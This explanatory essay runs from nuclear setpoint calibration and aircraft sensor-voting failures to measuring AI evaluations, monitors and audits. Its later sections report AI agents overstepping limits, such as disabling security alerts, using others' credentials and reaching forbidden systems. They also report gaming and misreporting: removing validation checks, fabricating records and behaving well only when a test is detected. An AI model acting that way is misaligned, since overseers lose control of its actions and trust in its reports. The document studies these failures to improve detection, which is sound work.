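Nuclear engineers call the threshold for an automatic protective action a setpoint. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a 2018 International Society of Automation standard for calculating setpoints, which the society lists as reaffirmed in 2025.

The calculation starts from the analytical limit, the true value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes that protection begins. This limit is below the level the plant must never exceed, because protective actions, such as dropping control rods into the core, take time. If that level is 115, the quantity doubles every ten minutes and the protective action takes two minutes, the analytical limit is 115/2^(2/10), or about 100.

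The engineer then subtracts an allowance for instrument error and, if desired, an extra margin. (If the danger lies in a low value, the engineer adds them instead.) The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which University of Tennessee researchers prepared and the agency published in 2006, gives a formula for the allowance. In simplified form it is

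√(A² + B² + (D + E)²) + bias.

A, B, D and E are random errors. A and B have unrelated causes, but D and E depend on each other, so the engineer adds D and E together before squaring. Any bias stays outside the square root and counts in full. If the engineer knows the size of the bias but not its direction, the engineer assumes it is in the harmful direction.

An instrument might have random errors of up to 2 units from calibration, 2 from drift and 1 from changes in room temperature. If their causes are unrelated, the random allowance is √(2² + 2² + 1²), or 3. Adding the errors would give 5, but all three are unlikely to reach their extremes in the same direction at once. If calibration error and drift depended on each other, the allowance would be √((2 + 2)² + 1²), or 4.1. Somebody therefore has to check that the causes are unrelated before using the smaller allowance.

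On the example curve, with a limit of 100, the reading at the limit is 66.7, a bias of 33.3 units. Subtracting that bias and 3 units for random error from the limit gives an alarm threshold of 63.7. An instrument that reads 3 units low will sound the alarm at a true value of 100, one with no random error at 93, and one that reads 3 units high at 87. An extra margin of 2 units would lower this range of true values to between 83 and 96.

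Putting the bias under the square root would be a mistake. The combined allowance would be √(33.3² + 3²), or 33.5, and the threshold 66.5. Because the bias is so much larger than the random error, this leaves almost no allowance for the random error, and an instrument that reads 3 units low would not sound the alarm until the true value reached 107.

Under the ISA standard, the engineer should allow for random error with an interval that covers 95% of errors, with 95% confidence. The confidence level accounts for limited data, since a standard deviation calculated from a few calibrations may be too small. If errors follow a bell curve and the engineer knows their mean and standard deviation exactly, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. That factor rises to about 2.2 when the mean and standard deviation are estimated from 100 calibrations, and to about 3.4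 with only ten. Where the data cannot support a statistical estimate, the standard calls for the engineer to choose a bounding value and document the reasons for it.

The estimate of drift between calibrations depends on how drift is assumed to accumulate. In an NRC example, a transmitter's maker specifies drift of up to 0.25% of calibrated span every six months, and the plant calibrates the transmitter every 24 months. If the drift continues in one direction, the four periods add up to 1%. If each period's drift is independent of the last, they combine to √4 × 0.25%, or 0.5%. The 1% figure is the cautious choice for setting the threshold, but 0.5% is the cautious choice when a technician is deciding whether an instrument has drifted more than it should, because a generous tolerance could hide a fault.

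### What early alarms cost

An allowance that prevents late alarms makes most alarms early. An instrument with a perfectly straight response and the same random allowance of 3 would sound its alarm at true values between 94 and 100. On the example curve, that range is more than twice as wide because the curve is less than half as steep near the limit. The table applies the same allowance to higher limits.

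| Limit | Reading at the limit | Threshold | True values at which the alarm may sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 87 to 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 97 | 177 to 200 |
| 600 | 150 | 147 | 514 to 600 |
| 1,800 | 180 | 177 | 1,338 to 1,800 |

With a limit of 1,800, the alarm may sound 26% below it. This is the same noise amplification that occurs with the inverse correction. Lowering the threshold avoids having to calculate a correction, but it can't restore information lost where the curve is flat.

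For a quantity that doubles every ten minutes, an alarm at 87 is two minutes early. The uncorrected alarm, with its threshold at 100, was ten minutes late, so the change is worthwhile in an emergency. The drawback is in normal operation. A plant that usually runs at 60 would hardly be affected. If it ran steadily at 87, about one instrument in 40 would already be in alarm and would stay in alarm, since calibration error and drift can last for months. The plant would have to run at a lower level, calibrate more often or buy an instrument with a steeper curve. Operators who do none of these will be tempted to raise the threshold, which removes the allowance.

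### The bias that counts is the bias in an accident

The calculation depends on using the right bias. An engineer who measured the bias at a true value of 10 would get half a unit. The same formula would then give a threshold of 100 − 0.5 − 3, or 96.5, and the alarm would not sound until the true value was somewhere between 176 and 198. The only mistake would be assuming that the bias at a safe level also applies at the limit.

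A gauge's surroundings also affect its error. The 2006 review lists accident conditions as a separate source of error, along with temperature, pressure and the resistance of electrical insulation. In the earlier example of a boiling-water reactor, heat alone made the level gauge read about 0.7 m too high, an error that calibration in a cool building would not reveal. If protection had to begin when the true level fell to 3 m, the threshold would need to be 3.7 m plus the random allowance.

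American law requires nuclear plants to have instruments that monitor important variables over the ranges expected in normal operation, lesser disturbances and accidents. This requirement is General Design Criterion 13, one of the NRC's basic design rules. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.97 describes ways to meet it for the instruments that operators use during and after an accident. The guide's second and third revisions, the NRC explains, contained a detailed list of variables to monitor, with design and qualification criteria for each variable's instruments. The fourth instead used performance-based criteria written by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering society. The fifth, *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), endorses the IEEE's 2016 edition with some exceptions. Performance-based criteria let designers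 fit the instruments to the accidents their own plant could have, but they make it easier to omit a variable by mistake than a fixed list does.

Owning an instrument with a wide range is easier than calibrating it. The NRC's *Proposed Guidance for Calibration and Surveillance Requirements to Meet Item II.F.1*, from 1982, deals with radiation monitors that the agency required after Three Mile Island. To test the top of a gas monitor's range on site, technicians would have to handle intensely radioactive gas, and releasing it afterwards could break the plant's own limits. The NRC therefore accepted a chain of substitutes:

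1. The maker or a contractor tests a few production models once with radioactive gas, at three or more levels, each at least a hundred times the one below.
2. Staff there prepare solid sources whose radiation resembles that of the gas.
3. Technicians at the plant use solid sources matched to these for routine calibration.

For monitors inside the containment building, the NRC recommended testing each detector model at enough points to show that its response was linear up to a million roentgens an hour, and testing each individual detector at a thousand roentgens an hour. The roentgen is an older unit of radiation exposure, and a thousand an hour would give a person a fatal dose within the hour. Above that level, which is one-thousandth of the top of the range, the plant relies on the detector behaving like others of its model. A detector with a manufacturing fault that made it saturate at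 10,000 roentgens an hour could pass its test.

### When one calibration point is enough

After the first full calibration, technicians often check a radiation monitor at a single level. The NRC's *Effluent Radiation Monitor Calibrations*, based on a 1985 memorandum, accepts this for detectors with an inherently linear response, such as scintillation detectors. The routine check then only has to show that the detector has stayed stable. The agency suggests choosing a level near the alarm threshold but doesn't require it.

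A monitor that uses a Geiger tube must also trigger an automatic protective action, such as closing off the release, at a level below the one where the first calibration showed appreciable saturation. For example, a paralysable counter with a dead time of 100 microseconds loses 5% of its counts at a true rate of about 510 a second, and its reading peaks at a true rate of 10,000 a second. If the plant treated a 5% loss as appreciable, the action would have to come below 510 a second. The automatic system would then act before the counter reached appreciable saturation or foldover.

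Operators still have to interpret the display after that point. The NRC describes a steam generator leak, in which radioactive water from the reactor passes into the steam circuit. As the leak gets worse, a Geiger monitor on the gases drawn from that circuit can saturate, and its reading falls. The agency wanted emergency procedures to warn operators about this. A written caution is a weaker safeguard than an overload circuit because someone has to remember it during an emergency, but it costs very little.

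Checking a sensor at only one point can miss a fault even if the sensor is linear, because one point cannot separate an error in the zero from an error in the slope, and the two can cancel there. Suppose a sensor's reading has become 5 + 0.9x, where x is the true value. It still reads 50 when the true value is 50, but it reads 95 when the true value is 100. An alarm set to sound at a reading of 97 would not sound until the true value reached about 102.

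### Comparing sensors while the plant runs

This became a practical dispute when American nuclear plants asked to calibrate less often. Technicians had been calibrating safety sensors at every refuelling, for $900 to $2,000 each, and fewer than 5% needed any correction, according to the NRC review. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, proposed online monitoring instead. While the plant was running, a computer would compare each sensor's reading with an estimate of the true value based on other sensors. At every refuelling, technicians would recalibrate the sensors that deviated and at least one from each group. An individual sensor could go up to eight years between calibrations.

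The NRC's first objection was that this would not check sensors over their full range, including the point at which they must trigger protection. A reactor spends most of its time at full power, where pressures and levels hardly change, so agreement there is evidence about only a small part of each sensor's range. The agency also pointed out that the estimate was less accurate than the reference in an ordinary calibration and could not be traced to a measurement standard. It added that technicians would have fewer chances to notice something odd about an instrument.

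EPRI answered the first objection with records of more than 6,000 past calibrations, which had covered more than the normal operating point. EPRI used them to estimate how far a sensor that looked right at full power might be wrong elsewhere in its range. It concluded that the method was still sound if engineers made an allowance for this possible error, called the single-point monitoring allowance. Its size depends on the type of instrument, and a plant with a type outside the study has to justify its own figure.

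The allowance reduces the deviation that a plant may tolerate before it declares a sensor inoperable. If the errors are independent, the tolerated deviation is

√(drift² + test equipment² + calibration² − estimate² − single point²),

where the first three terms are errors that the threshold calculation already allows for. The last two are the uncertainty of the computer's estimate and the single-point allowance. With a drift of 2 units and 1 for each of the other four, the tolerated deviation is √(6 − 2), or 2, compared with 2.4 without the last two terms. If the estimate's uncertainty were 2 and the single-point allowance 1.4, almost nothing would remain, and the method would be useless for that sensor.

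The NRC approved the general idea in 2000 with 14 conditions. One excludes sensors that always sit at the bottom or top of their range in normal operation, unless the plant can show that monitoring works for them. This would exclude many instruments built for accidents, such as a high-range radiation monitor that reads close to zero for years. The exclusion is sensible because such a sensor could be unable to register anything above zero and still agree perfectly with neighbouring sensors.

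The industry made little use of this approval. According to Shumaker's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, companies found a few of the conditions too restrictive and expensive. Shumaker works for Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), which sells the technique, but the years without adoption support this account. In 2020, AMS submitted a new method for pressure, level and flow transmitters only, and the NRC accepted it in a safety evaluation dated 11 August 2021. AMS says six reactor units have since received permission to use it and plants have applied for 11 more.

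The single-point problem remained. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* acknowledges that the measured quantity often never reaches the safety threshold, even during startup and shutdown. AMS's method collects data during both periods, which covers more of each sensor's range than full power does. Engineers then assess whether those data are enough to judge the sensor over the rest of its range. If not, the sensor stays on the old calibration schedule.

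Some evidence comes from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant that ran manual calibration and online monitoring side by side. The two methods agreed in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a sensor that passed manual calibration. In about 0.5%, manual calibration revealed a fault that monitoring had missed.

The 0.5% is a share of all calibrations, most of which involved healthy sensors, so it understates the share of faulty sensors that monitoring missed. According to the draft, roughly one transmitter in ten needs adjustment. If that held at Sizewell B, monitoring missed about one faulty sensor in 20, and if only 5% needed adjustment, it missed one in ten. AMS argues that the misses are acceptable because human error in routine manual calibration would have caused more faults over the same period. This is plausible, since every unnecessary calibration could leave an instrument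 worse than before. The comparison supports the method for pressure transmitters, whose behaviour away from the operating point engineers know from thousands of full calibrations, but it gives no reason to trust a saturating detector based on its readings at low levels.

### Models with a planted flaw

To calibrate an AI test in the same way, testers need a model whose true value they already know. A developer can make one by training a model to misbehave in a particular way. A separate team then tests the model without knowing what the flaw is or whether there is one.

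Planting the flaw at several strengths shows how the test's readings change as the danger grows. Suppose a developer trains three models to sabotage 1%, 5% and 20% of their programming tasks, and confirms those rates with records of the planted behaviour. If the test measures 1%, 4% and 8%, its response curve flattens at the dangerous end. To enforce a limit of 20% on the true rate, the developer would then set the alarm threshold at a measured rate below 8%. Testing a few models with no planted flaw would show how often the team raises a false alarm.

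Researchers can plant a weakness in capability tests too. They train a model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password, then use the password to measure what the model can do. Testers without the password try to draw out the same performance by other means, and the amount by which they fall short is the bias in their estimate. This checks for only one kind of error, which is underestimating a model that can do more than it shows.

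Such trials can't measure a detection rate precisely when they use few models. If a team finds the flaw in all 20 planted models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, since a team with that rate would find all 20 about one time in 20. Under the ISA standard, the developer would have to use 86% rather than 100%.

A more serious doubt is whether a planted flaw resembles one that arises by itself in training. Planting may leave traces that make the flaw easier to find, or the model may make no effort to hide it. Developers can narrow the difference, for instance by training the model to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, but a planted flaw is still a substitute. Technicians also use a substitute when they test gas monitors with solid radioactive sources, which they can trust because someone first tested the same model of monitor with radioactive gas. The equivalent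 step for an AI model would be to compare planted flaws with natural ones of known size, but testers haven't found the natural flaws that matter most.

Records of real use are another kind of reference, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, but only for behaviour that has already occurred often enough to count.

### Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out

A developer without a good reference can still leave an allowance by asking whether the evidence rules out that the model has reached the limit, rather than whether the best estimate has reached it. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

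In the threshold calculation, this means sounding the alarm when the upper end of the estimate's range reaches the limit. If a model saturates a sound test by passing every task, the range has no upper end, so the alarm sounds. Under the usual rule, a test without enough hard tasks may never produce convincing evidence that a model has crossed the limit. Using the upper end gives a developer who wants to avoid unnecessary restrictions a reason to pay for harder tasks.

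The drawback is again early alarms, and with current tests it is a large one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of METR's standard interval was about seven months of progress above the estimate. If later intervals are proportionally as wide, an alarm based on the upper end would sound about seven months earlier than one based on the estimate. During those months, the developer would restrict a model that might not need restricting. The developer usually also decides what counts as ruling something out, and can relax that standard under commercial pressure without changing the written threshold.

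A stated interval also does not account for bias. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, five of them impossible, a model with a true ability of 3 typically received an estimate of 2.25, with an interval from 1.6 to 2.9. A developer with a limit of 3 would see the upper end of that interval and wrongly conclude that the model was below the limit. The nuclear method would subtract the full bias of 0.75 from the limit, then about 0.65 for random error, which puts the alarm threshold at 1.6. A model with a true ability of 2 would usually trigger the alarm. The allowance is this wide because the test can barely distinguish between strong models.

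The calculation works in that example because its true abilities and faulty tasks are invented. In practice, a developer needs to know the test's bias at the limit, which is harder to measure than a nuclear instrument's. A laboratory can expose a detector to a million roentgens an hour before any accident produces such a field, but nobody can obtain a model of known ability beyond the strongest that exists. Human experts can write harder tasks, but they can only guess how well a stronger model would do on them, or in what ways it would fail. The ISA standard's fallback is a documented bounding value, which also requires a reason to think that the bound holds. For the level gauge, engineers can calculate the bound from the height of the water column and the known densities, but a developer has no comparable physical quantity to use.

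A developer can measure how accurate past extrapolations were. It could fit the response curve only to models from before a certain date, predict the next generation's errors, and compare the predictions with what testers later found. The differences would give a rough allowance for extrapolating one generation ahead. That allowance would be too small if the next generation brought a new kind of error, as happened when models began to recognise tests.

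## Cross-checking with redundant and different instruments

An allowance covers only the errors that somebody expected. A second instrument can expose an unexpected error, because the two readings will differ unless both instruments go wrong in the same way. Engineers call instruments redundant when they measure the same quantity, and diverse when they also work on different principles. Diversity protects against common-cause errors, which are errors that one cause produces in several instruments at once.

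### What averaging removes

Suppose n sensors measure the same true value. They share a bias b, and each has its own independent random error with standard deviation σ. The error of their average is b plus the average of the random errors. Squaring that error and averaging over many repetitions gives the mean squared error,

b² + σ²/n.

With a shared bias of b = −6 and noise of standard deviation σ = 3, the mean squared error is 45 for one sensor and 38.25 for the average of four. Adding more sensors never brings it below 36. If each sensor instead had its own independent bias, scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 6, averaging four sensors would reduce the error from 45 to 11.25.

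When sensors share a bias that grows with the danger, averaging their readings helps least when the danger is greatest. For example, suppose each sensor has the response curve x/(1 + x/200) and a random error of 3. At a true value of 10, using four sensors instead of one reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 3.0 to 1.6. At a true value of 100, it reduces the error only from 33.5 to 33.4. An engineer who tested the sensors only in normal conditions would conclude that the extra ones had nearly halved the error.

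### Medians and votes

One faulty sensor can shift an average a long way. If three sensors read 100, 101 and 160, the average is 120, but the median, or middle reading, is 101. When only one of three sensors is faulty, the median stays within the range of the two good readings, whatever the faulty one shows. Two-out-of-three voting applies the same idea to an alarm, which sounds when at least two of the three readings pass the threshold, or equivalently, when the median does.

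Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme, explains why designers add a third sensor. Two sensors are enough to reveal a failure, and the system can then switch off the function that depends on them. To keep the function running, the system needs a third reading to identify which of the two is wrong. Modern Boeing airliners have used two vanes to measure the angle of attack, and Airbus airliners have used three.

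Majority voting works well when sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors has a 1% chance of failing to respond in an emergency, at least two fail in only about 0.03% of emergencies. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the vote fails in about 0.12% of emergencies, four times as often, and adding more sensors that share this cause can't bring that below 0.1%.

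### Flight 888T

Two failed sensors can also outvote a working one. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, in southern France, with seven people on board. XL Airways Germany had leased the aircraft from Air New Zealand, and the flight was a check of its systems before its return to the owner, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

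Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the cruise. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) reports that tests for the investigation confirmed that a high-pressure jet could force in enough water to block a sensor once the water froze. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the BEA's finding that the two vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

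Both vanes froze at angles that were normal for cruise. Each vane's reading then stayed fixed, so its error was close to zero at first and grew by one degree for every degree that the true angle increased. The aircraft's computers did not warn the crew, because the vanes had stopped at almost the same time and almost the same angle.

About an hour into the flight, the captain slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the automatic protections that should keep it from stalling. He began at around 4,000 feet, far below the altitude Airbus specifies. The protections relied on the stuck sensors and never activated. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the stall warning sounded at 99 knots, with the nose 18.6 degrees up. The captain lost control during the recovery. The recordings end 62 seconds after that first warning, and nobody survived the crash.

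The third sensor, which was still working, triggered the stall warning. Satcom Guru treats the accident as proof that majority voting is flawed. The BEA's account of the cause gives equal weight to the crew's improvised demonstration. The pilots had no training for such checks, and they waited for the protections to engage while the aircraft slowed to stall speed. A sound voting system would probably have saved them anyway, since the protections exist to stop an aircraft from slowing that far.

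### The correct sensor, rejected

The BEA's findings don't explain how the computers combined the three readings, but a report on a 2014 incident does. Germany's air accident bureau (BFU, 2015) reports that two sensors on an A321, a longer version of the A320, froze in position at about 4.5 degrees while the plane climbed out of Bilbao. The computers compared each sensor with the average of all three and rejected any that differed from it by more than a set amount. They used only the first two sensors for further calculations unless they had rejected one of those.

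A rule that rejects any sensor too far from the average of all three favours two sensors that agree. If two read the same and the third differs from them by d, the average lies d/3 from the pair and 2d/3 from the third, so the third always reaches the rejection limit first. With two frozen sensors at 4.5 degrees and a working one at 1.5, the average is 3.5, which is 2 degrees from the working sensor and only 1 degree from the frozen ones.

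On the A321, the computers rejected the correct sensor. The frozen readings were too high, so the protections activated needlessly and pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The crew stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet but had to pull back on the controls continuously for most of the next hour.

The crew received a fault message about the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. After looking at the three values again, the technicians wrote that the first two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off the second unit, which disabled the protections and restored normal control. The aircraft landed safely.

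All three sensors were the same model, so they shared any weakness it had. European regulators later ordered airlines to replace certain types of sensor that were more vulnerable to bad weather. Two American rules, listed by the US Department of Transportation, dealt with the computers instead. One required monitoring that could better detect several blocked sensors at once. The department says the other, which required a further software upgrade, followed reports of multiple blockages.

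### Checks on a different principle

One cross-check on Flight 888T did work. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The stuck vanes made the two weights differ, and a cockpit display showed the message "CHECK GW" (gross weight), which the crew did not notice.

In level flight, lift equals weight, and at a fixed angle of attack and flap setting, lift varies with the square of the speed. If the aircraft slows from 250 to 200 knots while the measured angle stays the same, the first computer will calculate a weight 36% lower, while the second will subtract only the weight of the fuel burned. This discrepancy grows as the aircraft approaches a stall, which is when the agreement between the vanes is most misleading.

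Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, examine three other checks, using flights by an A320 research aircraft. Each depends on different conditions:

- The first compares the direction the aircraft is moving with the direction it is pointing. It ignores wind, so at an airspeed of 200 metres a second, an updraught of 5 metres a second would put it off by about 1.4 degrees.
- Another calculates what angle the wings would need to produce the measured lift. It requires a good aerodynamic model, which the researchers fitted to more than 360 manoeuvres, and a correct air-pressure measurement, which ice can spoil, as it did on Air France 447.
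- The remaining check works out how fast the angle should be changing. A vane that stays still while the nose pitches up quickly gives itself away, but in steady flight nothing changes and a frozen vane looks normal.

All three checks use the inertial reference system, which measures acceleration and rotation from inside the aircraft, so an error there could affect them all together. Raab and Fezans consider this less of a danger because the system isn't exposed to the weather and its errors would probably be inconsistent, which makes them easier to spot.

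### The disagreement test

How far apart must two readings be before somebody should act? A difference between readings m₁ and m₂ contains the random errors of both. If these are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A common test therefore flags a disagreement when

|m₁ − m₂| > k√(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The designer chooses k. With k = 3, two unbiased instruments whose errors follow a bell curve will trigger the test by chance about once in 370 comparisons. If each has a random error of 3, their readings must differ by more than 12.7 to trigger it.

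The average difference equals the first instrument's bias minus the second's, so any bias they share cancels and the test cannot detect it. In the table, the first instrument again has the curve x/(1 + x/200), which levels off at 200. The columns give the chance that a single comparison with a second instrument triggers the test.

| True value | Second instrument is exact | Second levels off at 400 | Second has the same curve |
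|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Comparison with the exact instrument reveals the growing bias well before the true value reaches 200, the level at which an uncorrected alarm set at 100 would sound. Comparing averages of 25 readings from each instrument would reveal the bias sooner, detecting it about half the time when the true value is 24. Averaging more readings does not help if both instruments have the same curve.

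The middle column is most likely to mislead. At a true value of 100, the two instruments read 67 and 80 on average. They differ by only 13, but their readings are 33 and 20 too low. Two instruments can therefore disagree by much less than either one's error. At Fukushima, two water-level channels gave readings within a metre of each other, and both were wrong by several metres.

Two different instruments can also give conflicting readings when both are correct. Raab and Fezans found that during one brisk test manoeuvre, the aircraft's rotation made the airflow angle at the vane differ by about a degree from the angle near the centre of the aircraft. A cross-check that ignored this difference would raise a false alarm.

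### When neither instrument is known to be right

When two instruments disagree, people may have to act before they know which is wrong. For a warning, the safer course is usually to believe the more alarming reading. If a missed danger causes a loss L and a needless response causes a loss F, responding is worthwhile when the probability that the alarming reading is right exceeds F/(F + L). If L is 20 times F, that threshold is just under 5%.

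After an incident investigated by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Airbus removed a cockpit message that could tell crews, when air data disagreed, that a stall warning might be false. Airbus had decided that such a false warning was only a theoretical possibility, and it wanted pilots to rely on the stall warning.

Automatic actions that can kill need the opposite rule. The original software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down based on one angle-of-attack sensor, and bad readings set off the events that led to the crashes of Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302. In the redesign, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the computer compares both sensors and disables the function for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than a calculated threshold. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that the pilots must also be alerted to the disagreement. Switching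 off is acceptable here because the aircraft can fly without the function, but an alarm that did the same would be useless in an accident where its sensors disagreed.

When two instruments disagree, an independent third source can show which one is wrong. During a take-off that the BEA investigated, the pilots received an alert that their airspeeds disagreed. They quickly identified the right-hand display as wrong because the left-hand display matched the standby indicator. The A321's crew instead compared their airspeed with the speed their handbook gave for the aircraft's pitch and engine power.

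Lemme argues on Satcom Guru for testing each sensor on its own, which avoids the need for a vote. A large constant error in an angle-of-attack vane should show up during the take-off run, and a vane whose reading suddenly jumps by an impossible amount should fail the test at once. Lemme thinks such tests would have caught the failures on both 737 MAX flights. A vane frozen at a plausible angle is harder to catch this way, because its lack of movement is the only sign of a fault.

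### OpenAI's three methods

AI developers also combine several kinds of measurement. In December 2026, OpenAI described three methods it uses to judge whether its models behave as intended, and argued that together they provide stronger evidence than any one alone.

Fixed tests score each model generation on the same set of tasks. They check for known failures, such as bypassing an explicit denial, concealing an obstacle from the user or carrying out another agent's unauthorised request. OpenAI's main concern about these tests is evaluation awareness.

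Monitoring looks for misbehaviour during training and real use. During training, changes in the number of flagged cases help staff decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. In one case from internal use, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI lists several blind spots:

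- Monitors may miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear.
- Users and tasks change, which makes it hard to compare one model with the next.
- A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents anyone from learning what the model would have done without it.
- Internal use reflects the work of OpenAI's researchers, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

OpenAI runs adversarial audits in which AI agents use a large amount of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. An agent changes the task or environment, watches how the model responds, and adapts its next attempt. This can reveal failures that are too rare to appear in routine use or too harmful to wait for. Audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an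 audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, staff confirm the finding and write a new test for it.

A failure found in an audit proves that the model can fail in a situation the auditor built, but it doesn't show how often users will create that situation. One failure in 10,000 audit attempts is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor.

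### Which blind spots do the methods share?

The three methods draw their evidence from different sources, but they share causes of error. The table covers replayed conversations separately because OpenAI uses them to compare models on real tasks.

| Cause of error | Fixed tests | Replayed conversations | Monitoring real use | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognises an artificial setting | Affected | Affected | Little affected | Probably affected |
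| Grader or monitor misses misbehaviour | Affected | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Failure is rare in ordinary use | Missed unless somebody wrote a test for it | Often missed | Often missed | Less often missed |

OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects replayed conversations as well as fixed tests. Audits probably have the same weakness, because the auditor alters tasks and environments. The second row is a problem if the same AI grader, or similarly trained graders, judge every method's results.

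Suppose each of three methods has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If they miss independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. But suppose half of each method's misses come from one shared cause, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. All three then miss the tendency about 10% of the time, more than 12 times as often as a developer who assumed independence would expect.

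Models with planted flaws could help measure how often different monitoring methods fail together. Testers would apply every method to the same flawed models and count how often all of them missed the same flaw. If that happened much more often than their separate miss rates would produce by chance, the methods would share a blind spot. The flaws would have to include some that the model hides when its inputs look like a test, or the trial would leave out the most important shared error.

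The disagreement test can also compare results from a fixed test with results from monitoring real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of 400 test runs but in only 3% of 400 comparable cases from real use. The standard errors are 1.5 and 0.9 percentage points, so with k = 3 the disagreement test flags any difference above 5.2 points, including this one of 7 points. OpenAI has found a gap in the same direction, with models respecting warnings more often in real use than in a matching test.

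The test may be overstating the danger, or the monitor may be missing more misbehaviour in real use. Until it knows which, a cautious developer would plan for the 10%. Low rates from both the test and the monitor may also be wrong, because a model that behaved well in tests and hid its misbehaviour from monitors in real use would produce the same result.

Records that don't depend on a grader's judgment would make the monitoring more diverse. For example, a log of network connections records an agent's attempt to reach a forbidden system, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. During its tests, the UK's AI Security Institute learned of one such attempt from a security alert. Logs can reveal misbehaviour that a grader overlooks, but they cannot correct for a model that behaves differently under test.

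### An outside team at OpenAI

Outsiders can provide another check if they have enough access and don't depend on the company's own conclusions. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, set out the terms of one attempt in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026. Its staff were to work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring). On that timetable, findings could not be expected before mid-January 2027.

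The agreement gives Transluce access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their unedited written reasoning. Transluce's staff can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents that argue for a model's safety. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

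Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions there too.

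The ban on publishing results about internal-only models limits the public value of the check. A company's newest and most capable models are often unreleased, so the published findings may leave out the models whose tests are least reliable. Transluce has promised to disclose which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so readers would at least know where the evidence was incomplete.

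The pilot's value will depend on what Transluce does with its access. Rereading transcripts can reveal misbehaviour that OpenAI's graders missed, but if a model behaved well because it recognised the test, the transcript will show only good behaviour. The model's written reasoning may reveal some of these cases. Transluce can also run some of its own tests, which would be more independent, although a model might recognise those too.

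Two separate reviews of the same transcripts would allow a rough estimate of how many cases of misbehaviour both had missed. Suppose OpenAI's graders find 60 cases and Transluce finds 50, of which 40 are the same. Transluce has found two-thirds of OpenAI's cases. If it has also found two-thirds of all cases, the total is 50 divided by two-thirds, or 75. The two reviews found 70 different cases between them, so about five remain undiscovered. This assumes that cases that are hard for one reviewer to find are no harder than average for the other. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, the overlap will be misleadingly large and the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes cases that neither reviewer could recognise.
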